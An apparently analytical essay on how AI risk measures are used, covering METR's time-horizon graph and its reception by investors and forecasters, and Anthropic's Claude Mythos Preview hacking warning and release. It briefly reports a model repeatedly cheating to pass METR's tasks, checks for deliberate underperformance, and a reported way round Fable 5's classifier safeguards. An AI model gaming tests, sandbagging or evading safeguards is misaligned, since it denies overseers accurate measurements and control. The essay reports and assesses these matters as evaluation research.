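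Christiano's claim that agents would be comparatively easy to supervise has held up in part. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, METR's founder Beth Barnes said it had been a good sign that models did their hardest thinking in written English, where people could read it. But she warned that reinforcement learning was eroding this advantage. This training rewards a model for reaching the right answer, whether or not anyone can follow the steps. Some reasoning that OpenAI had published already contained odd shorthand and broken sentences.

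The premise about what outsiders know has changed more. In 2023 few people outside the field had used an agent. By 2026 many people worked with AI every day, and *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* argues that they could therefore judge much of its ability for themselves, even if their impressions were about six months out of date. They still couldn't see the models that companies had not released, and this gap worried Barnes. She suggested that testing a model just before release might even do harm if it delayed the release, because outsiders would then have less time to discover that the model was dangerous before the company built a stronger one. Christiano's argument that outsiders need information is now more convincing for unreleased models than for released ones.

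His expectation that evidence would lead to precautions has come true only in part, though Soares was too pessimistic in fearing that nobody would have a plan. In 2024, 16 companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. In many such commitments, a developer agrees to improve security or pause training if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Open Philanthropy reported in 2025 that the British and American AI institutes had examined new models before release using several of the tests it funded, including Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises. The foundation also judged that the tests were not yet good enough for the role governments and companies had given them. Models already scored close to the maximum on some, and the foundation invited researchers to build harder ones, with tasks that would take leading experts days.

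## METR's time-horizon graph: a risk measure that investors adopted

In March 2025 METR published a graph that measures AI progress in human working time. For each model, it shows how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR wanted people outside the AI companies to see how fast agents were approaching the ability to do AI research. Christiano had recommended this kind of openness in 2023. Investors found the graph useful because customers will pay for work that takes a professional several hours.

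### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of computer tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has full instructions and a result that software can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. A few very slow attempts distort this mean less than they would an ordinary average. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

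Agents tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining number, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it as the 50% time horizon.

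Suppose an agent attempts ten 15-minute tasks, ten one-hour tasks and ten four-hour tasks, six times each. Out of 60 runs at each length, it succeeds in 48 (80%) at 15 minutes, 30 (50%) at one hour and 12 (20%) at four hours. A curve with h of one hour and k of 1 fits these results exactly. The agent's 50% time horizon is therefore one hour, but its 80% time horizon is only 15 minutes.

The hour measures how difficult a task is, not how long this agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent also can't necessarily do half of everything that takes a person an hour. In METR's tests, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks of around that length and failed every time on another third.

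METR also warns that its professionals come to each task without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer, so someone who already knew the project would often be faster. The horizon also varies widely between kinds of work. In a note for METR, one of the paper's main authors reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen. He put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

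### From seconds to a working week

GPT-2, the model OpenAI withheld in 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released shortly before the graph, reached about 50 minutes. Between the two models, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months.

Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The following January, METR (2026) revised its measurements and estimated about 131 days for the period since 2023. *METR Time Horizons* interpreted the same revision as showing a doubling every 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth in a year.

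By then METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. The January revision enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of those took people eight hours or more. With so few long tasks, a few results can change the estimated horizon a lot. On the curve with k of 1, an agent that completes 70% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of about 19 hours, while one that completes 80% has a horizon of 32 hours. With 31 tasks, that is a difference of about three tasks.

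The uncertainty grew as the estimates rose. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who had joined METR since running her survey, advised against taking the figure literally. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its calculations had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

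Cheating made the problem worse when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because the model repeatedly found illegitimate ways to pass. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

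On 20 November 2026 METR published a long-awaited update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added much longer tasks and open-ended ones that call for judgment. Faisal (2026), citing reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. But most of the human completion times in the new collection are estimates, because paying experts to spend weeks on test tasks is slow and expensive.

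The pace of growth is much better established than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis did not test whether METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could bias the results.

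*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a different weakness, which is that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The AI researcher Nathan Witkin went further and called METR's method "a hair's breadth from being totally useless." That is too harsh about the long-run trend, but fair enough if someone is using the graph to rank two leading models.

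### What METR wanted to see coming

The graph was part of METR's effort to foresee a point at which AI systems do so much of the work of building their successors that progress becomes much faster. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict years of progress compressed into months. Governments would have little time to respond if they learned of this speed-up only after it began. A time horizon measured in hours of research and software work gives them a rough idea of how far away it might be.

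The paper's author wrote that the most important results were the horizon's long-run growth rate and the date it implied for reaching one working month, or 167 hours. At the original pace, that date was 2030. If models could complete week-long tasks in November 2026 and the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a month during 2027, three years earlier. This calculation depends heavily on estimated task times, but METR built the graph to inform people of possible changes like this.

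A month-long horizon would not show that AI could replace a researcher. METR's author pointed out that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that last for months involve working with other people. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work a company can hand over to AI, because an agent that fails on a long task may leave more complicated problems for a person to fix. To convert horizons into research speed, METR would need to know how much time people spend instructing agents, waiting for them and checking their work. METR later looked for a research speed-up more directly, in its work inside Anthropic.

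Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November tasks asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models were improving, and METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

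### Sequoia's curve to bet on

In January 2026 the American venture capital firm Sequoia Capital told company founders that agents able to work through long tasks were, for practical purposes, already artificial general intelligence. Its essay *2026* called the agents' performance the "one exponential curve to bet on" and cited METR's seven-month doubling as evidence. Extending the trend, the essay projected that agents would reliably complete a day's worth of expert work by 2028, a year's worth by 2034 and a century's worth by 2037.

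METR's data can't support the last of those dates. At 2,000 hours a year, a century of work is 200,000 hours, which is 12,500 times the 16-hour limit above which METR later called its measurements unreliable. METR's author had called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". Sequoia acknowledged that agents still failed and could probably work reliably for only about 30 minutes, but it told founders their ambitious plans had just become realistic.

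Sequoia's essay is clear evidence that a well-known investor used a risk measure to promote AI, but it doesn't show that the graph changed where the firm put its money. The essay doesn't tie any investment to METR's results. It relies more on products already in use, including coding agents that Sequoia thought had crossed an important threshold in the previous few weeks. A year earlier, the firm had published an essay calling reasoning models the most important new frontier in AI. Sequoia would probably have been enthusiastic about agents in 2026 even without METR's graph, though it would have needed other evidence for its dates.

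Investors other than Sequoia followed the graph. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint of a New York Times article from April 2026, described it as an obsession of AI researchers and Wall Street investors. The article suggested that crediting the graph with holding up the world's stock market might be only a slight exaggeration. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon had made much the same joke in November 2025. A graph that shows AI still improving quickly is useful to anyone arguing that high share prices are not a bubble, and an article in The Atlantic used METR's graph in that debate.

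The New York Times article also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had competed to beat each other's time horizons, and that companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope of keeping the curve rising. The article didn't name a budget or a deal that depended on the graph. Companies were already investing billions in larger language models in 2023 and had strong commercial reasons to want better agents.

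The graph may have appealed to investors partly because it uses hours of skilled work, which an investor can multiply by wages to estimate what the work is worth. A score on a mathematics test is much harder to convert into money. Investors also have less reason to dismiss the graph as a sales pitch because METR gets most of its money from philanthropies, although the large AI companies give it free computing.

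### A law that the industry decided to obey

In July 2026 the contributor to METR's test tasks who had turned against general measurements used the graph as the main example. The contributor looked at some of the most widely read writing that cited it, including the articles in The New York Times and The Atlantic and Sequoia's essay, and found that it did not seem to emphasise safety more than other writing about advanced AI. The contributor thought the graph had probably brought more money into AI, because venture capitalists tend to follow one another.

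The contributor's most original argument was a comparison with Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. He said in 2000 that the law had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy." Chip companies accepted the rate as the pace they had to match and invested enough to keep up. On this view, METR's graph helps to cause the growth in AI that it predicts, even if no laboratory deliberately trains for a higher score.

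The comparison suggests a plausible mechanism, but Moore ran one of the companies that had to keep up, while METR doesn't build models. For the parallel to hold, a laboratory would have to plan its spending or release dates around the horizon. The New York Times account of companies competing over scores is some evidence that this happens, though a company can boast about a good result without having planned for it.

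A reader replied that the graph could not have influenced the models on it that came out before March 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *METR Time Horizons* points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests, also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. METR published its graph a year later, so the graph can't have started that acceleration and could at most have helped to sustain the faster pace.

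The same reader argued, less convincingly, that AI improves predictably with computing power and better methods, regardless of anyone's will, so the trend is closer to physics than to Moore's law. But METR's graph plots ability against calendar dates, and those dates depend on investors' willingness to pay for computing power. If the graph persuaded them to pay sooner, the curve would rise faster, even if the relationship between computing power and ability stayed the same.

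### Training on work that a computer can check

Laboratories train models on tasks similar to METR's, whether or not they aim to do well on its graph. Rewards in reinforcement learning are easiest to set up when software can check the result, and METR also needs software to check results so that it can score thousands of attempts cheaply. A METR author acknowledged that any task a computer can grade could also be used for training. To keep its tests from overstating what models can do in real work, METR would in effect have to build more realistic training tasks than the laboratories do, which he considered hard.

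METR keeps some of its tasks private, so companies can't train on the answers. But a model that has practised thousands of similar coding problems will do well on the private ones too. That can be real progress, because customers also need working code. The results become misleading when people assume the model has improved just as much at work that software can't grade.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the size of the gap. According to Faisal's summary, OpenAI's model reached an 80% success rate only on real work that took people about 16 minutes, and Google's only on work that took about 9 minutes. Naam calculated that estimates based on METR's graph were 33 times as high for OpenAI's model and 41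 times as high for Google's.

The gap probably can't be measured as precisely as those ratios suggest. Naam derived the METR figures from the models' scores on the Epoch index, not from METR's own tests. Some tasks set by employees may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But these problems alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap, which also fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

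The evidence therefore shows that laboratories train their models heavily on the kind of work METR measures, but not that METR's measurements are the reason. Code is valuable to customers, useful in AI research and easy to check, which would be enough to explain the effort. There would be clearer evidence of METR's influence if companies put unusual effort into a skill that raised their models' time horizons but had little commercial value.

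### Forecasters and governments

The graph's most clearly documented use is in forecasting. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, called it the best benchmark available for predicting very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In January 2026, Cotra used it to predict that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had reached half that length, and she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering felt much too conservative.

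But forecasters who accept all of METR's measurements can still disagree by decades about how soon AI will automate research. METR's author noted that changing one assumption in the AI Futures Project's model, about how much the growth of time horizons would speed up, could put the first fully automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050. There was little data from which to choose a value.

The graph has also reached people who advise governments. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a broad survey of research on AI's abilities and risks. This calls for the same caution as Sequoia's essay, because a citation shows that the report's writers found the graph useful, but not that a government passed a rule or spent money because of it. Benefits to the public may also be harder to trace than investments, since an official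 who starts to take AI seriously may not record that the graph was the reason.

METR has used the measure more directly to judge whether models are safe to develop further. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 as an assessment of whether that model, or others soon to follow, posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR also reviewed the model's reasoning to check that it wasn't deliberately underperforming, and asked OpenAI to answer a list of questions about the test. For GPT-5.1, METR extended the time-horizon trend by six months, deliberately assuming fast progress, and concluded that further development would pose little risk of the kinds it had studied.

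In that case the measure reassured people, which weakens the charge that it only feeds excitement about AI. A developer can also use such a conclusion to justify continuing. But without a measured trend, METR would have had to either ask for a pause it couldn't justify or let development continue with much less idea of what might happen in the next six months.

### When METR found that AI slowed people down

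METR also published a result that made AI look less useful. In a 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers did some of their work with AI tools and some without. They thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but their work took 19% longer with AI.

The trial is consistent with the graph. It measured people working with AI tools, including the time they spent giving instructions and correcting mistakes, while the graph measures agents working alone on self-contained tasks. A model can become much better at those tasks and still slow down a programmer who already knows how to do the job.

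Unflattering results can also spread. The New York Times reported that sceptics seized on METR's trial as proof that the revolution in AI coding was mostly hype. The graph and the trial seem to have reached different audiences, or at least been used for different purposes. Sequoia's essay, published the following January, cites the graph but not the trial.

METR could add a point to the graph whenever it tested an important new model, and each point brought more attention, an advantage that has little to do with flattery. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) described days when the whole technology world seemed to be waiting for the next update. A trial is slow to run and produces a single number, so even a striking result will probably hold attention for less time.

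A finding can also go out of date while people are still quoting it. In a follow-up in early 2026, METR estimated that AI tools were probably making developers about 20% faster. The original result was still good evidence about the tools and programmers METR studied in 2025, but by the time The New York Times reported both results in April, it was a poor guide to what a programmer could expect from newer tools.

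## Claude Mythos Preview: a danger warning that was also a product launch

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic warned that its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. METR had nothing to sell when it published its graph, but Anthropic's announcement also listed the companies that could use the model and the price they would later pay. Within nine weeks Anthropic had raised $65 billion and begun selling a new model of the same class to everyone, with its hacking abilities blocked. Critics concluded that the warning had been advertising.

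### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely.

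An attacker who finds a flaw still has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software should not allow. Anthropic's researchers worried most about this step, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at it as one of the main reasons for the limited release. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. The researchers had not trained it specifically to hack, and attributed the ability to general improvements in programming and reasoning. Because the improvements were general, the warning was also good news for investors and customers, and Anthropic published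 record coding scores on the same page.

Anthropic gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to look for flaws in their own programs and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.8 in May.

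The company did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but it said from the start that it eventually wanted all its customers to have models of this class. It would first need safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous output, which it planned to test on a less capable model. It also argued that the new hacking abilities gave the United States and its allies another reason to keep "a decisive lead" in AI, so its warning about danger included an argument for racing.

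Fortune had reported the model's existence in March after a data leak, so Anthropic could not have kept it secret by staying silent in April. Anthropic could still have published less. The partners needed the model and the reports of flaws in their software, but not the coding scores.

### What outside testers found

The best independent evidence comes from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles in which it had to break into a prepared system. No model could solve any puzzles at that level before April 2025. The testers also had the model attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that they estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps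 on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The model failed to complete a simulation involving industrial equipment, though it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems there rather than the equipment itself. Neither simulation had active defenders or penalized the model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. In May the institute tested a newer version, which took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

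The institute built the targets itself, so these results confirm that the model could hack, but not that it had found thousands of flaws in real software.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests and put the model seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. According to Epoch AI, some people had judged the two models equal because they had sometimes compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, and because both models scored close to the maximum on several tests. Much of the estimated lead comes from a few tests, including one that Anthropic created and two whose development it supported. But the British simulations, which Anthropic did not help design, also contributed to the lead.

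Nearly all these tests measure how well a model writes exploits. There is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record in May was 262% above its 2025 level, but Anthropic had just paid for a lot of searching. Carlini and colleagues ran a thousand searches of OpenBSD for less than $20,000. At that rate, $100 million would buy at least five million searches, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The security startup AISLE claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

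Results varied between projects. Developers had already used other AI tools to check curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that the model did better than the earlier tools. But Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Both results make sense if curl had few flaws left to find. Overall, Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview improved the search mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. These improvements are useful because people have to check every report, but they are less dramatic than Anthropic's announcement implied.

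### The charge of fear-based marketing

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". He had an obvious interest in talking down a competitor, but people without that interest made similar complaints. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing a "fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims until everyone believed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, which he said was untrue. Epoch AI's evidence does not settle that dispute, but it does contradict the view that the model's hacking ability was all hype.

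The media critic Jim Naureckas relayed an argument by Brian Phillips of The Ringer about why a company would frighten people with its own product. According to this argument, a company can't justify a trillion-dollar valuation by offering a useful but unreliable tool, but it might by claiming to have built something that could destroy humanity. Talk of danger also makes the product's everyday faults look like early problems that will pass. This is a plausible motive for exaggerating, so it matters how much of the original claim outsiders could check.

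Very little could be checked in April. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained that the evidence was vague. Carlini and colleagues could describe fewer than 1% of the flaws because developers had not yet fixed the rest, and they admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. The figure of thousands of serious flaws was largely an extrapolation. Professional reviewers had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

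Anthropic published hashes of many of the reports it was keeping back so that others could check them later. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and nobody can work out the document from the code. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can recalculate its hash and see whether it matches. A match proves that Anthropic had the report in April, but not that the flaw was serious or that nobody else had found it.

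An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave better evidence on 22 May. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had by then checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real but only 1,094 (62.4%) were serious. The model had rated 6,202 flaws as serious in all, so the true number of serious flaws was probably about 3,900. The claim of thousands held up, but the model overrated severity much more than the first 198 reports had suggested.

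Outsiders still had trouble following what happened to the flaws. In June, Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the company's public list showed only 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had announced 88 security advisories. In several cases, developers seemed to have fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it, which suggests that someone else had found it first. Anthropic has since published much more. By 2 November, developers and other bodies had issued 733 public identifiers for flaws on the list, though these include discoveries by other Claude models. Khlaaf's complaint was fair in April but is much less so now.

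### The release in June

The AI researcher Gary Marcus made his version of the charge in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, where he pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had leapt after the warning and that the model was suddenly safe enough to sell two months later. He called the routine "scare, hype, release" and traced it to OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, which several of Anthropic's founders had worked on.

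Anthropic's own statements make the timing look awkward. On 22 May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos Preview. Six days later it told customers to expect such models in the coming weeks. On 2 June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) still described the necessary safeguards as ones the company had "yet to develop". On 9 June it announced that the safeguards were ready and released Claude Fable 5. It had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026).

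Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company released Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers pick out requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, which then go to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that in tests where nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to win a reward for finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests. None found one, although the AI Security Institute made progress in a short test.

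Anthropic also said later that outside testers had been trying to break the safeguards for weeks before the launch. If so, the safeguards already existed on 2 June, and the company's statement that day was at best badly worded. Anthropic may have been waiting for the last test results, but its launch announcement mentions only months of gradual improvement and doesn't explain what changed in the final week.

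Marcus was wrong, though, to suggest that Anthropic had started selling what it had called too dangerous. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a version that would not do cybersecurity tasks. Claude Mythos 5, the version without those restrictions, went only to existing partners. Anthropic has kept this distinction and offers the latest version of Mythos only to organisations it has vetted (*Claude Mythos 5.2*). If Anthropic had invented the danger to get attention, it would have had little reason to keep turning away security customers.

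The June sales pitch also left out the hacking ability that had made the model famous. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Penn as telling customers that Fable 5 would lower their "overall cost per task" despite its high price. An outside testing firm, Artificial Analysis, confirmed that the model was good at general work, ranking it first on its overall index, four points ahead of Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Fear may have made people curious about the model, but customers were paying mainly for programming and office work.

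### What the warning could have earned

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Investors value Anthropic at $380 billion |
| March | Fortune reveals the model's existence; Bloomberg reports that Anthropic may go public as soon as October |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits access to it |
| May | Anthropic's revenue passes a rate of $47 billion a year |
| 22 May | Anthropic reports that it and its partners have found more than 10,000 serious flaws |
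| 28 May | Anthropic raises $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion |
| About 1 June | Anthropic files confidentially to go public |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens |
| 12 June | The US government restricts access, and Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

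Anthropic's plan to go public makes the marketing charge more plausible as an explanation of its motives, because a company that expects to sell shares within months has an extra reason to want attention. The warning can't have caused the plan, though, because Bloomberg's report on it, cited by AlgeriaTech, came out before the April announcement.

Anthropic's valuation had also been climbing steeply for a year. It was $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding*, so it had grown sixfold by February 2026. By the end of May it was two and a half times its February level. That monthly pace was faster than before, which fits the idea that the warning helped.

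Revenue, however, grew even faster. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*, reports that its annual rate rose from $10 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May. Investors in May paid about $20 for each dollar of yearly revenue. In February they had paid more than that, unless revenue had already reached about $18.5 billion, nearly double its level at the end of 2025. Growing sales could therefore account for the whole increase in valuation. The warning might have kept investors from becoming more cautious as the company grew, but if it added hundreds of billions of dollars to the valuation, it probably did so mostly by bringing in customers.

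The warning brought in few customers for Mythos Preview itself, because hardly anyone could buy it. Even if the partners had used the whole $100 million in two months and paid for it, that would be a rate of $600 million a year, less than 2% of the increase in revenue. The warning could have increased sales of Anthropic's other models, for instance by persuading a bank's managers that the company was ahead of its rivals. Nolan lists the model's debut as one reason for Anthropic's momentum, along with a surge in consumer users and the widespread adoption of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by businesses. Nobody has published figures that separate these causes.

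The investors who commented on the deal in Anthropic (2026) talked about businesses using Claude for complicated work and did not mention Mythos or hacking. This is only weak evidence that the warning didn't influence them, since investors would be unlikely to say publicly that a frightening story had impressed them. The warning's clearest commercial benefit may be to a smaller product, Claude Security, which scans customers' code for flaws and suggests fixes. Anthropic promoted it in both its May and June updates on Project Glasswing, next to its advice that everyone improve their defences quickly.

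### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales by withholding the model. If, for illustration, a full release in April would have raised its revenue by 10%, the delay cost it about $800 million at May's rate of sales. That is little more than 1% of what Anthropic raised from investors that month.

The true cost may well have been lower, because Anthropic was short of computing power. It told Fortune that its systems had struggled to keep up with demand, particularly at busy times. Running a large new model for everyone would have taken chips away from customers already paying for Claude Code. Even in June, the company included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks and planned to charge extra after that until it had more capacity. A limited release therefore suited Anthropic commercially as well as on safety grounds, so withholding the model is weaker evidence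 of sincerity than it first appears. Still, a company that cared only about money would probably have rationed the model by price instead of giving its partners scarce computing power for free.

The warning may also have weakened Anthropic's control over its own product. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a way round the safeguards, but argued that the method revealed only minor flaws that other companies' models could also find. Anthropic later restored both models. Officials might have acted without the April announcement, but a company that has publicly called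 its model dangerous is poorly placed to argue that the danger is ordinary.

### Flaws fixed before the wider release

The warning's direct benefit was that developers repaired flaws before many people had models like Mythos Preview. By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic did not say how many the partners had fixed. Mozilla's repair of 271 flaws in Firefox is the best-documented success. Palo Alto Networks' latest release included more than five times as many fixes as usual, and Oracle was repairing its products several times faster than before.

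Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, moved much more slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by the same date Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all kinds to 281 projects. Developers had fixed 97 of these flaws, including 75 of the 530 serious ones. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some developers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they could not keep up.

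Open-source developers have fallen further behind since. Anthropic (2026) says that by 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and that 629 of those flaws had been fixed. The number without a known fix had tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. That overstates the danger somewhat, because some reports are false alarms and developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But a fix protects only the people who install it. Nine weeks of restricted access gave large companies a useful head start, while most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still there when Fable 5 came out. Blocking Fable 5's hacking abilities was therefore at least as important as the delay.

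Anthropic could have got many of these flaws fixed without a public announcement, by giving the model to the same partners and reporting flaws privately. But publicity probably helped bring in organisations outside the original group. Anthropic says that Project Glasswing led many others to check their own software with models already on sale. One of those models was Opus 4.7, which customers of Claude Security used to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Some of these customers would have bought a scanning tool anyway, but the rest bought one because of the warning, which therefore both reduced risk and increased Anthropic's sales.

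## Claude Mythos Preview: how rival companies and states responded

Most of Anthropic's main rivals were already working on AI that finds software flaws when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The announcement may have changed what they released and when, but its effect on governments is clearer. By August, American officials had delayed the general release of one new model and forced two others off the market, and Chinese officials were drawing up countermeasures.

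### What OpenAI had planned before April

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the score of OpenAI's models on a set of hacking puzzles rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" cyber capability under its safety policy. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out.

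In February 2026, OpenAI also began giving security professionals fuller access to its models. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), dated 5 February, describes a programme for vetted users, with $10 million of free use for defenders. The company predicted that many developers would soon offer models with strong hacking skills, including models that anyone could download. This was before Fortune revealed the existence of Mythos in March.

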